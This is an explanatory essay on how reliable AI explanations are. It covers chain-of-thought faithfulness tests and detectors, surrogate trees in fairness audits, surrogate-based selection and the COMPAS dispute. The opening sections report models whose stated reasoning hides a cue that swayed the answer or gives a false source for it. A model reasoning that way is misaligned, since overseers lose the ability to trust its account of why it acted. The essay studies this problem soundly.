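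OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version of the cue test in which a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads Astra's reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The score depends on both missed influences and false alarms. Averaged over these and other tests, Astra's reasoning was less informative than Sol's at most lengths, and Astra also tended to write less. On one set of health questions, the difference remained when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. The cue shifted Astra's answers there, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers on the same questions cited the cue more often than Sol's did. This reverses Young's pattern, so a reviewer who can see both the reasoning and the answer should check both.

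### From a disclosure rate to one explanation

A disclosure rate of 70% does not mean that a given explanation has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose a lender's model assesses 1,000 applications, each containing a note in which a branch manager recommends rejection. The model mentions the note in 70% of the cases where it changed the decision, and never mentions it otherwise. A loan officer reads one explanation that does not mention the note and wants to know how likely it is that the note decided the case. If $q$ is the share of decisions that the note changed and $d$ is the disclosure rate, the probability is

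$$P(\text{note decided}\mid\text{no mention})=\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d)+(1-q)}$$

| Decisions changed by the note | Changed, note not mentioned | Unchanged, note not mentioned | Chance that the note decided the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 900 | 3% |
| 500 | 150 | 500 | 23% |
| 900 | 270 | 100 | 73% |

The disclosure rate is the same in every row, but the chance that the officer is misled about the note rises from 3% to 73%. The rate cannot reflect this because it leaves out cases where the cue had no effect. To interpret a disclosure rate, a reviewer also needs to know how often the cue changes answers. In Young's experiment, the text cues changed the answer in about a third of runs.

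Even the 3% counts only errors about the note. Suppose that in 200 of the 900 unchanged cases in the first row, the applicant's postcode decided the outcome but the explanation cited debt. Then 230 of the 930 explanations that do not mention the note would be false, or about 25%. A test that only inserts notes from managers would miss the other 200. Explanations that do mention the note can also be wrong about everything else.

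If the lender suspects that something in the file, such as the note, influenced the model, it can remove that item and run the model again several times. For influences nobody has thought of, the lender has to decide how many undetected cases it can tolerate.

### What an omission shows

Researchers disagree about whether a low disclosure rate makes stated reasoning a bad explanation. In *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez and colleagues challenge the assumption that a chain of thought makes a model interpretable. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought make this assumption, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. On this view, an explanation that omits the decisive factor has failed, even if the rest is sensible. If this view is right, omissions should be common even in long and fluent reasoning, and a reader should not take the omission of a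 factor as evidence that it had no effect. The cue tests support both points. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that omitted a cue tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so lack of space does not explain their results.

METR argues that people should treat the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need to write down what it can work out at once, but if it needs to write to solve a problem, the relevant steps should appear in the text. Models should therefore often leave simple cues out of their reasoning and rarely leave out complicated ones. METR first showed that the models it tested could interpret three of Anthropic's original cues correctly without writing anything. It then wrote 131 cues of varying difficulty, some requiring arithmetic or counting the letters in a sentence. It attached them to math problems that the models had failed in all ten attempts,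 so a correct answer almost certainly came from the cue.

In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without writing out their steps, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This strongly supports the prediction, but it depends on a relaxed standard of faithfulness. In one of METR's examples, a model claims to have seen a multiplication in a dream and then does the calculation that the clue called for. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are visible, even though the stated source is false. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they did not do so reliably, even when the clue was complicated.

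Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, defend stated reasoning on different grounds. They argue that any short text must leave out much of what happens in a network, so an omission may make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. In their tests on three small models, when adding a cue switched the answer, at least 80% of the explanations did not mention the cue. Yet replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis often changed the answer, in up to 60% of these cases for one model, so the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. They also found that unmentioned cues acted partly through the reasoning. For example, a professor's opinion might lead the model to write a one-sided analysis, which then leads it to the professor's answer.

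Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. For the professor cue, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that the explanations are incomplete, but it is weak evidence for anyone who reads only one explanation, because a 13% chance of a mention in each attempt would be enough to produce an 89% chance of at least one in 16. Extra attempts made little difference for the metadata cue and a visual marker.

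Much of the disagreement is about which claim an explanation has to support. Zaman and Srivastava show that the reasoning can be part of how the model reaches its answer. But as a claim about what the model relied on, an explanation that omits a forbidden characteristic the model used is misleading, even if every sentence in it influenced the decision. METR accepts that its optimism doesn't extend to such cases, and gives using protected characteristics to review a resume as an example of simple behaviour that the reasoning may not reveal. Its argument is stronger for behaviour that takes planning, such as inserting a hidden flaw into a large program.

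The boundary between simple and complicated tasks also moves as models improve. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as saying that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". If METR is right about why reasoning is informative, such a model's reasoning will be informative about fewer tasks.

### Detectors of unfaithful reasoning

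Some researchers build detectors that judge each piece of reasoning automatically. METR prompted OpenAI's o3 to judge whether the model had used a clue, giving it the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. This detector identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those that did not. It did almost as well when the clues were simple and the reasoning often failed to mention them.

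These figures may not carry over to other uses. The runs with clues involved problems too hard for the model, while the runs without clues involved problems it could sometimes solve, so the detector may have benefited from differences between the two sets. Detection is also easier in mathematics, where a correct answer with no real derivation looks suspicious, than in lending, where a loan file nearly always contains some respectable reason for a refusal. When the behaviour is rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. If one run in 100 used a clue, about four in five of this detector's warnings would be wrong.

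Judging whether reasoning is faithful has proved much harder than judging whether the model used a clue. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of detector on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight model families. Every existing detector's AUC fell by at least 0.15 on new subjects, models or languages. One detector's AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.48 across languages, no better than guessing. Transfer between models in the same family gave an AUC of 0.58 to 0.66, and transfer from open-weight models to closed ones gave 0.52 to 0.60. The closed models were from the Claude 3 and GPT-4o generation, so the study does not measure performance on current ones. But anyone who applies an existing detector to a newly released model faces the same transfer problem.

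The detectors' verdicts were also unstable. Over 80% of the instability came from random variation between runs, although Mohammad and colleagues had expected most of it to come from new conditions, such as rewording or translation. Their own detector, SIFT, uses the model's internal activity and gives no verdict on cases unlike those it was trained on. It scored 0.72 on a combined measure of stability and sensitivity, against 0.67 for the best single alternative, but gave no verdict on 51% of the cases. Combining four runs of an ordinary detector scored 0.71, so a reviewer could get most of the benefit by repeating the test.

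More runs cannot remove every error. Mohammad and colleagues prove that a detector based only on a model's responses to a fixed set of changes cannot distinguish two models that respond identically, even if the reasoning is faithful in one and plays no part in producing the answer in the other. Training a detector also requires examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Unfaithful examples can be made by inserting a decisive cue that the reasoning does not mention, but a detector trained on them learns to treat omission as unfaithfulness, the assumption that Zaman and Srivastava reject.

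## How disagreement becomes a wrong decision

The vendor's decision tree agrees with the lending model on 98% of the 10,000 past applications, of which 9,000 came from the larger group and 1,000 from the smaller. Suppose the auditor accepts a gap in approval rates of up to 5 percentage points. The tree approves 6,300 applicants from the larger group (70%) and 690 from the smaller (69%), a gap of 1 point. The model's own gap could still be 21 points, because all 200 disagreements could be applicants from the smaller group whom the tree approves and the model rejects.

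### From disagreement to approval rates

Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the model approves applicant $x$ and 0 if it rejects them, and let $g(x)$ be the same for the tree. Let $e$ be the share of all applicants on whom the two disagree, $p$ the share of applicants who belong to a group $G$, and $e_G$ the share of that group on whom they disagree. The group's approval rate under the tree differs from its rate under the model by

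$$\left|\mathbb{E}[g(X)-f(X)\mid G]\right|\leq e_G\leq \frac{e}{p}$$

The first inequality holds because each disagreement changes the number of approvals by one, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel. The second holds because a group cannot contain more disagreements than there are in total. For the smaller group, 2% divided by 0.1 is 20 percentage points.

The same limit applies to the gap between the groups, where $p$ is now the smaller group's share. A disagreement in the larger group moves the gap by 1/9,000 and one in the smaller group moves it by 1/1,000, so the error in the gap is largest when all the disagreements are in the smaller group and go in the same direction. In every row of this table, the tree's gap is 1 point and the tree agrees with the model 98% of the time.

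| Where the 200 disagreements fall | Model's gap |
|---|---|
| Smaller group, all approved by the tree and rejected by the model | 21 points |
| 180 in the larger group and 20 in the smaller, all widening the gap | 5 points |
| Larger group, all rejected by the tree and approved by the model | 3.2 points |
| Either group, equally many in each direction | 1 point |
| Smaller group, all rejected by the tree and approved by the model | −19 points |

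A surrogate's errors come largely from whatever it is too simple to represent. If the model has a special rule for some members of the smaller group and the tree has no branch for it, the errors will all fall in that group and in the same direction. This can produce the result in the first row, which would be extremely unlikely if the tree's errors were random.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted rules of this kind in models that predict how stroke patients will fare. In one logistic regression, they lowered the log-odds of death by 1 for patients aged 65 or over who had both a language deficit and a loss of part of the visual field. This would lower a predicted risk of 50% to 27%. The rule affected 7% of patients, and a similar flaw in a second logistic regression affected 11%. The surrogate, a regression with 42 terms,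 had no term for either combination of symptoms, yet its R-squared was at least 0.968 for every logistic regression in the study. A reviewer who relied on that score would have had no reason to look for patients whose risk the model understated.

### The decision margin

The decision margin is the distance between the value an explanation reports and the limit at which the decision would change. The tree reports a gap of 1 point and the limit is 5, so the margin is 4 points. The auditor can be sure that the model passes only if the largest possible error is no bigger than the margin $m$:

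$$\frac{e}{p}\leq m\quad\text{or}\quad e\leq p\,m$$

Here that means the vendor's tree can disagree with the model on at most 0.1 × 4% = 0.4% of applications, or 40 out of 10,000, but it disagrees on 200.

| Gap shown by the tree | Decision margin | Most disagreement allowed, 1% group | 10% group | 50% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5 points | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 point | 4 points | 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% |
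| 3 points | 2 points | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 4.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.005% | 0.05% | 0.25% |

Whether 98% agreement is enough therefore depends on the sizes of the groups and the gap the tree shows. It would be just enough if the two groups were the same size and the tree showed a gap of 1 point. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, even 99.9% would be too low. Agreement for real trees is often well below these figures. Balagopalan and colleagues trained a neural network for intensive care to treat men and women alike, then fitted a tree that agreed with the network on 94.9% of cases.

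The same calculation applies to false alarms. If the tree showed a gap of 8 points, the auditor would want to stop the model, but with 0.3% disagreement the model's real gap could be 5 points, which is within the limit. With 2% disagreement, the auditor could be certain that the model fails only if the tree showed a gap above 25 points. These figures cover only the 10,000 applications on file. For future applicants, the auditor would also have to allow for sampling error and changes in who applies.

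### Disagreement counted by group

The 0.4% requirement is so strict because the vendor's figure doesn't show where the disagreements are. If the auditor knows the rate in the larger group, $e_L$, and in the smaller, $e_S$, a tighter limit applies. Writing $\Delta_g$ for the tree's gap and $\Delta_f$ for the model's,

$$|\Delta_g-\Delta_f|\leq e_L+e_S$$

If the tree disagrees with the model on 2% of each group, the overall disagreement rate is also 2%, five times the limit from the first calculation. Even so, the gap can be off by at most 4 points, so the model passes. If the tree matched the model on everyone in the smaller group, it could disagree on 4% of the larger group, or 3.6% of all applicants.

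Less detailed information also helps, such as how far agreement for the worst-served group falls below the average. Balagopalan and colleagues reported this shortfall, and *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) also uses it. With 98% agreement overall and a shortfall of 3 points, disagreement in the smaller group could be at most 5%, in which case it would be about 1.7% in the larger group. The largest possible error in the gap would fall from 20 points to 6.7, which is still more than the margin.

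Counting the direction of each disagreement removes the uncertainty altogether. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's gap equals the model's gap plus the difference between the groups' average signed errors:

$$\Delta_g=\Delta_f+\mathbb{E}[g-f\mid L]-\mathbb{E}[g-f\mid S]$$

Suppose the tree wrongly approves 90 applicants in the larger group and wrongly rejects 90. In the smaller group it wrongly approves 15 and wrongly rejects 5, so it overstates that group's approval rate by 1 point. The model's gap is then exactly 2 points, although the tree and the model still disagree on 200 applications.

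Comparing groups by signed error can give quite a different impression from comparing them by agreement. On the income data that Balagopalan and colleagues used, a tree's agreement with a neural network differed by 3.4 points between men and women, but the average signed errors differed by only 0.5. The network's own gap between the sexes was about 16 points, so the tree reproduced it nearly correctly. On their reoffending data, a tree's agreement with a logistic regression differed by only 0.1 points between racial groups, but the signed errors differed by 1.2. An auditor who compared only agreement would have worried about the tree for the income data, although the tree for the reoffending data misstated the gap between groups by more.

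### Measuring the model's gap directly

Counting disagreements by group requires both the tree's decision and the model's decision for each applicant. Anyone who has both sets of decisions can calculate the model's approval rates without the tree. If only the vendor has them, the vendor can report the model's approval rates as easily as the disagreements, and the auditor has to trust the vendor either way. So if the vendor will run the model on the 10,000 applications, the auditor should measure the gap directly.

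Liu and Yang's experiment supports direct testing. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models and wrote a script that could only submit patients to a model and read its predictions. The script found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra, with the same access, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Both had help, since Liu and Yang knew what kinds of flaw they had planted when they wrote the script, and they named the same three kinds in their instructions to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also raised many false alarms, and 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check failed their test, mostly because the effects were real but small. About 15% were not found in the model at all.

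Explanations remain useful when queries are expensive. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) audited language models that score text, such as comments that might be hate speech, to find out how much better a model ranks comments about one group than about another. They looked for two surrogates that match every score collected so far, one with the largest possible difference between groups and one with the smallest. They then queried the comments on which the two disagreed most, which narrowed the range of possible differences.

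This method needed 144 queries on average to come within 0.02 of the true difference in AUC for a hate speech model that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately biased. Sampling the groups at random needed 5,956. For a commercial model that matched biographies to professions, the figures were 340 and 1,748. The advantage shrank when they needed less precision. For an error of 0.05 on the biographies, the method needed 148 queries and random sampling needed 212. The surrogates became reliable copies of the model only after roughly 500 to 750 queries, so Hartmann and colleagues used them to choose queries, not to replace the model. A lender with 10,000 applications and a model that scores each one in a fraction of a second would get little benefit from reducing the number of queries.

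An explanation can also suggest what to measure. The auditor in the lending example knows which two groups to compare, but the model might mistreat a group that nobody thought to list, such as self-employed applicants under 25. A tree with a branch for these applicants would alert the auditor, who could then query the model to check whether it really mistreats them. The other use for explanations is to answer questions that approval rates cannot, such as which features the model relies on.

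### Reliance claims without a bound

No calculation like $e/p$ exists for reliance claims. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. In a lending version, $x_1$ might be an income score and $x_2$ a neighbourhood score that the lender has promised not to use. The model approves an applicant if $x_2\geq 0$, and the surrogate approves them if $x_1\geq 0$. Since $x_1=x_2$ for every applicant,

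$$e=P\left(\mathbb{1}[x_1\geq 0]\neq \mathbb{1}[x_2\geq 0]\right)=0$$

As in the earlier example of home ownership and length of employment, the surrogate predicts every decision correctly but identifies the wrong feature. The explanation can therefore be entirely wrong even at zero disagreement, so a stricter fidelity requirement cannot limit this kind of error.

Real features are rarely identical, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove an approximate version. Let $B$ be the model and $E$ its best surrogate, and write $L$ for the rate of disagreement between two models. Let $B_+$ be the closest model to $B$ that doesn't use the forbidden feature, and $\epsilon_R$ the rate at which $B$ and $B_+$ disagree. Finally, let $E_+$ be the best surrogate for $B_+$ that also avoids the feature, and $\epsilon_A$ the extra disagreement with $B_+$ that this restriction causes. Then

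$$L(E_+,B)\leq L(E,B)+2\epsilon_R+\epsilon_A$$

Suppose the best surrogate disagrees with the model on 1% of applicants, a model without the neighbourhood score could reproduce all but 0.5% of the decisions, and the restriction on the surrogate adds disagreement on another 0.5%. A surrogate that never mentions neighbourhood can then agree with the model on at least 97.5% of applicants. Any reviewer who accepts that level of agreement could be misled. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed law students such an explanation of a bail model, and it misled most of them.

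An auditor who can submit made-up applications can separate the income and neighbourhood scores. One applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$ is enough, because the surrogate approves them and the model rejects them. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, call a property testable if two models that agree on every possible input must also agree on that property. Claims about mechanism are not testable in this sense, but sensitivity to a feature is, although only with inputs outside the data, because the two models above are indistinguishable on the data.

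Testing whether a model relies on a feature can be slow with queries alone. The auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ only in that feature and see whether the decision changes. If it would change for 1% of such pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of finding one. Yadav and colleagues show that an explanation can sometimes reveal this reliance in one query. A counterfactual explanation gives the closest input on which the model would decide differently. If the model is linear, that input differs from the original in each feature in proportion to the feature's weight, so the features that change are exactly the ones the model uses.

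This result depends on the auditor knowing that the model is linear and on the vendor supplying true counterfactuals. The auditor can confirm that the decision changes at the input the vendor supplies, but it is harder to confirm that no closer input would change it. Other explanations help less. An anchor, which describes a region where the prediction stays the same, may in the worst case give the auditor no more information than the prediction itself, although typical anchors did reduce the number of queries in experiments.

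The test is even harder when the auditor cannot set one feature independently of the other, as in a trial where raising people's incomes also leads some of them to move. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows that the number of observations needed to separate the effects of two features with correlation $\rho$ grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\rho)^2$. Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this minimum by about 100.

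### Choosing the best of many candidates

So far the auditor has judged one model against a fixed limit. People also use surrogates to choose among many candidates, where a few errors can do far more damage. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies surrogates that predict the results of expensive experiments, such as how well a new material will perform. A researcher scores thousands of candidates with the surrogate and picks the highest-scoring one.

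Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R-squared close to 1 and still pick the worst candidate. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0. The surrogate predicts every value correctly except for one candidate with a value of 0, which it scores at 1.1. Its R-squared is 0.9995, but that candidate is chosen because it has the highest score. A surrogate can also pick correctly with a very low R-squared. If two candidates have true values of 0 and 1 and the surrogate predicts 0 and 10, its R-squared is −161, but it still picks the better candidate.

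Two surrogates with the same mean squared error can also lead to opposite results. Suppose one of 100 candidates is worth 10 and the others nothing. A surrogate that is off by 2 on every candidate still picks the right one, since it scores that candidate at 8 or more and the others at 2 or less. Another surrogate is exactly right except that it scores one worthless candidate at 20, so it picks that one. Both have a mean squared error of 4.

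The problem grows with the number of candidates, because picking the highest score favours candidates that the surrogate overrates. If the surrogate overrates a share $p$ of candidates by more than some tolerance, the probability that its choice from $N$ random candidates is one of them can be as high as

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is about 10% for 10 candidates and 63% for 100. The problem remains even when the surrogate's errors are unbiased. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, the surrogate's score for the chosen candidate is too high by an average of about 1.5 points with 10 candidates and 3.2 points with 1,000.

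This is the worst case, and many surrogates do much better. Ma and Zhao fitted two linear surrogates by the same procedure to predict how well different settings of a classifier would perform. One overrated 24.7% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the other overrated 25.2%. When each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, the first never led to an overrated choice and the second always did. The difference depended on whether the overrated candidates also had the highest scores, which a random sample does not show.

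### Audits that imitate the decision

Ma and Zhao therefore propose audits that repeat the decision. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, measures that candidate's true value, and repeats with new pools. The auditor needs about 300 measurements to show with 95% confidence that the surrogate picks an overrated candidate from a pool of 100 at most 1% of the time. An auditor who measured random candidates would have to show that at most one in 10,000 is overrated, which takes about 30,000 measurements with no failures.

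Showing that the surrogate's choice is nearly the best in its pool takes more measurements, because a good candidate that the surrogate underrated is never measured. Ma and Zhao's audit checks how often a new random candidate beats the surrogate's choice by more than the tolerance. For pools of 100 and a failure rate of at most 10%, it takes about 6,000 measurements. They prove that the number of measurements needed for any audit with this guarantee must grow in proportion to pool size.

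They compared this audit with R-squared on 432 surrogates for three tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two tasks involved choosing settings for different kinds of machine-learning model, and the third involved choosing designs for neural networks. Half the surrogates were trained on a random sample of candidates and half only on the worse-performing ones. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and how much worse the surrogate's choice was than the best candidate in a pool of 100. A value of 1 would mean the measure ranks the surrogates perfectly.

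| Task and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, random sample | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Boosted trees, worse half | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Support-vector classifier, random sample | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Support-vector classifier, worse half | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Neural network designs, random sample | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| Neural network designs, worse half | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.33 |

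The first column is less impressive than it looks because an audit with thousands of rounds nearly reproduces the outcome it predicts, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. The column for 120 rounds is a fairer comparison, and the audit still did better than R-squared in every row. R-squared was reasonably informative for boosted trees and poor for neural network designs, and a user could not have known from the score alone whether it was informative.

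In another experiment, Ma and Zhao started with perfect predictions and raised some of them. Errors no larger than the tolerance did no harm, even when they affected 20% of candidates. Larger errors did, but correcting candidates in order from the highest prediction down repaired the surrogate after 50 to 530 corrections. When candidates were corrected at random, 6,400 corrections did not repair it in any case.

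### From experiments to explanations

Ma and Zhao's proofs make no assumption about where the surrogate's scores come from, so they also apply when a reviewer uses explanations to choose among models. Suppose a lender considers 50 models, each with its own decision tree, and picks the one whose tree shows the smallest gap. Every model has a true gap of 6 points and should fail the 5-point limit, but the gap shown by each tree is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single model would pass by luck about one time in six. The model the lender picks would pass almost every time, and its tree would show an average gap of about 3.8 points. A vendor who fits 50 trees to one model and sends the auditor the most favourable one creates the same problem, and the auditor might never learn about the other 49.

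A lender who wants to know whether its trees are good enough for choosing models should measure the real gaps of the models the trees pick, not those of a random selection. Few lenders have enough models for 300 rounds, but they can query the chosen model before deploying it. As with the two linear surrogates, one surrogate can be safe and another from the same procedure useless, so a vendor who retrains the model and fits a new tree cannot rely on the old tree's results.

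Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's choice is always within a tolerance of the best if and only if it never reverses the order of two candidates whose true values differ by more than that tolerance. This is the right standard for choosing the fairest of several models, but not for checking a model against a fixed limit. Trees that understated every model's gap by 3 points would rank the models perfectly and still pass one whose true gap of 7 points is over the limit. Comparing models also requires more accurate readings. A reading checked against a fixed limit can be off by the whole decision margin, but when two models are compared, both readings can be wrong, so each has to be accurate to within half the difference between the models.

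The correlations measured in those experiments do not carry over to explanations, because the surrogates there predicted how well a design would perform, whereas a surrogate used as an explanation copies a model that the auditor may be able to query. A correlation of 0.33 for R-squared on neural network designs, for example, does not estimate how well R-squared would predict errors in a lending audit. Screening with a surrogate and measuring only the designs it chose reduced the number of measurements per good neural network design by a factor of 25, not counting the work of training and auditing the surrogate. That reduction matters much more when each measurement is a laboratory experiment or a full training run than when it is a query to a lending model.

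These audits also need a true value to compare with the surrogate's score. The auditor can measure the true approval gap by running the model on real applications. To check a reliance claim, the auditor would have to vary each chosen model's features separately, because in the example with two identical features, no number of rounds on real applicants would reveal an error.

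## Cases in which explanations misled reviewers

A surrogate can match a model on every real case and still be wrong about which features the model uses. That does not show how often explanations mislead people, so researchers usually build a model with a known flaw, give people an explanation of the model, and ask whether they would use it. The best-known dispute over a model in use concerns COMPAS, a commercial risk score for criminal defendants, but its formula is secret, so nobody outside the company can settle who was right.

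### The bail study

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a close surrogate could persuade people to deploy a model they would otherwise reject. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the US. Their model labelled each defendant as risky (likely to flee or commit another crime) or not risky. Before the test, 47 law students marked which of the 37 features in the data such a model should and should not use. The model used race and gender, which the students objected to most, and left out past jail terms and past failures to appear in court, which they most wanted included.

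Of these students, 41 then took part in the main study. Each saw either the model itself, which was a readable set of rules, or one of three explanations in the same format. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked the students whether they trusted the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and failures to appear | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
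|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The students' decisions depended on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, as their written reasons confirm. Nearly everyone who saw the full model rejected it, so most of those who saw the first or third explanation wrongly cleared it. The researchers designed those explanations to mislead, and a vendor that wanted to hide something about its model could do the same.

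Reviewers would not have noticed the problem from the fidelity scores. Among 10,000 defendants, the second explanation would differ from the model on 110 and the third on 180. A reviewer with both explanations could have preferred the more faithful one, but a reviewer with just the third would have seen only its fidelity score of 98.2%.

The students also knew from the instructions that the explanations were only correlational, and that leaving race out of the rules was therefore not a statement that the model ignored it. Despite this warning, most students treated the absence of race from the rules as evidence that the model did not use it.

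The sample was small, with about ten students per group, judging by the percentages. The 9.1% willing to deploy the model after seeing it in full were probably one student in 11. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between 9.1% and 88% in only about one in a thousand such studies. But if 70% means seven students out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, so the study cannot show that mentioning jail terms and failures to appear made the third explanation more persuasive than the first. Another limitation is that the participants were students, although 16 of the original 47 said they knew the bail process in depth.

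Six more students from the same pool used an interactive version, in which they could ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them would have deployed the model. This is encouraging, but with so few students, the true share who would deploy it could be over 60%. Nobody in the study judged a sound model, so the result doesn't show whether the students found the flaw or would have become suspicious of any model. When a user asks about race, the tool sorts its rules by race, so race could appear in the answer even if the model ignored it. Before relying on interactive explanations, an auditor would need to know how often they cause false alarms.

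### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Northpointe, which sells it, does not publish the full calculation. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and fitted a logistic regression to predict who would receive a medium or high score instead of a low one. The regression, described in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used age, sex, the seriousness of the charge, the number of prior offences, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

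In a regression across 6,172 defendants, the coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.61. For a man aged 25 to 45 who faced a felony charge, had no prior offences and did not reoffend, the regression gives a 17.9% chance of a higher score if he was white and 25.9% if he was black. ProPublica reported this difference as "45 percent more likely".

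*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) argued that much of the apparent effect of race could be an effect of age. ProPublica had sorted defendants into three age groups (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), so its regression treated an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old as the same age. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, Rudin and colleagues wrote that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but the published version describes the three groups correctly.

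To find out how COMPAS used age, Rudin and colleagues plotted the raw scores behind the 1-to-10 ratings against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed these scores belonged to people with no criminal record or other risk factors, leaving only age to explain them. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which age had a linear effect, which would have put the lowest scores on a straight line, but they formed a curve. For violent crime, the raw score fell by about 0.2 a year up to the age of 22, but by less than 0.03 a year after 48. An 18-year-old would therefore score about 0.6 higher than a 21-year-old because of age alone, although ProPublica's regression did not distinguish between the two ages. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white ones, so the regression could have attributed some of the effect of age to race.

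Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores for general reoffending and used four kinds of model to try to predict what remained, with and without race. The root-mean-square error was between 0.521 and 0.573 without race and between 0.506 and 0.562 with it. They concluded that COMPAS probably depends on race only weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

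However, adding race to a model can improve its accuracy only slightly even when scores differ substantially between groups. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by 0.25 points in a way that the other features do not capture. Adding race would then reduce an error of 0.521 only to 0.506, the improvement that Rudin and colleagues found for one of their models. On their own age curve, a defendant in their twenties would have to be more than four years younger to score 0.25 points higher. Their result is therefore compatible with a real difference, whether it comes from race or from something related to it. They also had none of the 22 questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse that contribute to the scores. They acknowledge that nobody without access to COMPAS can verify their hypotheses.

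Northpointe replied that its equation was an informal description for practitioners, not a technical account of the model. Rudin and colleagues answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) that practitioners or reporters could easily take an equation literally. The vendor's own explanation was therefore also a poor guide to the model. Northpointe added that COMPAS counts arrests, while Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had originally found only a weak relationship between COMPAS scores and criminal history, and it became somewhat clearer when they switched to arrests.

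When Northpointe earlier called ProPublica's regression misspecified, ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the regression was meant to find a relationship between race and high scores, and that age, sex and criminal history could not account for that relationship. Rudin and colleagues reproduced the large race coefficient, so the association in ProPublica's regression is not in doubt. They object that the association does not show what COMPAS uses. But ProPublica's claim that age could not account for the relationship also depends on the regression having treated age correctly.

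ProPublica also had evidence that did not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues object that these rates do not account for age or criminal history, and that a model using age alone would look just as unfair by this measure. That disagreement is mostly about what fairness requires, and a more faithful surrogate would not resolve it.

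Later papers mostly sided with the critics. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses the case to argue that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well without describing what the model computes. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls ProPublica's conclusion unwarranted because other models might fit the scores without using race. Its experiment found good models that don't rely on race, but this evidence is indirect because those models predicted reoffending rather than COMPAS scores.

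*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes a more informative analysis. Instead of fitting one surrogate, an analyst considers every model of a given type that fits almost as well as the best one, and reports the lowest and highest reliance on race among them. Reliance is the model's error after the analyst swaps the values of race between people, divided by its original error:

$$MR(f)=\frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

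A value of 1 means no reliance. When race is correlated with age, the analyst can measure what race adds beyond age by swapping race values only between people of the same age. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) also examines many models that fit COMPAS scores well, because factors other than race may explain the differences. If reliance on race varied widely across these models, a reviewer would know that the data cannot determine how much COMPAS relies on race, which a single coefficient does not show. The range may still exclude COMPAS's actual reliance if COMPAS is a different type of model from those the analyst considered.

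### Planted signals in image models

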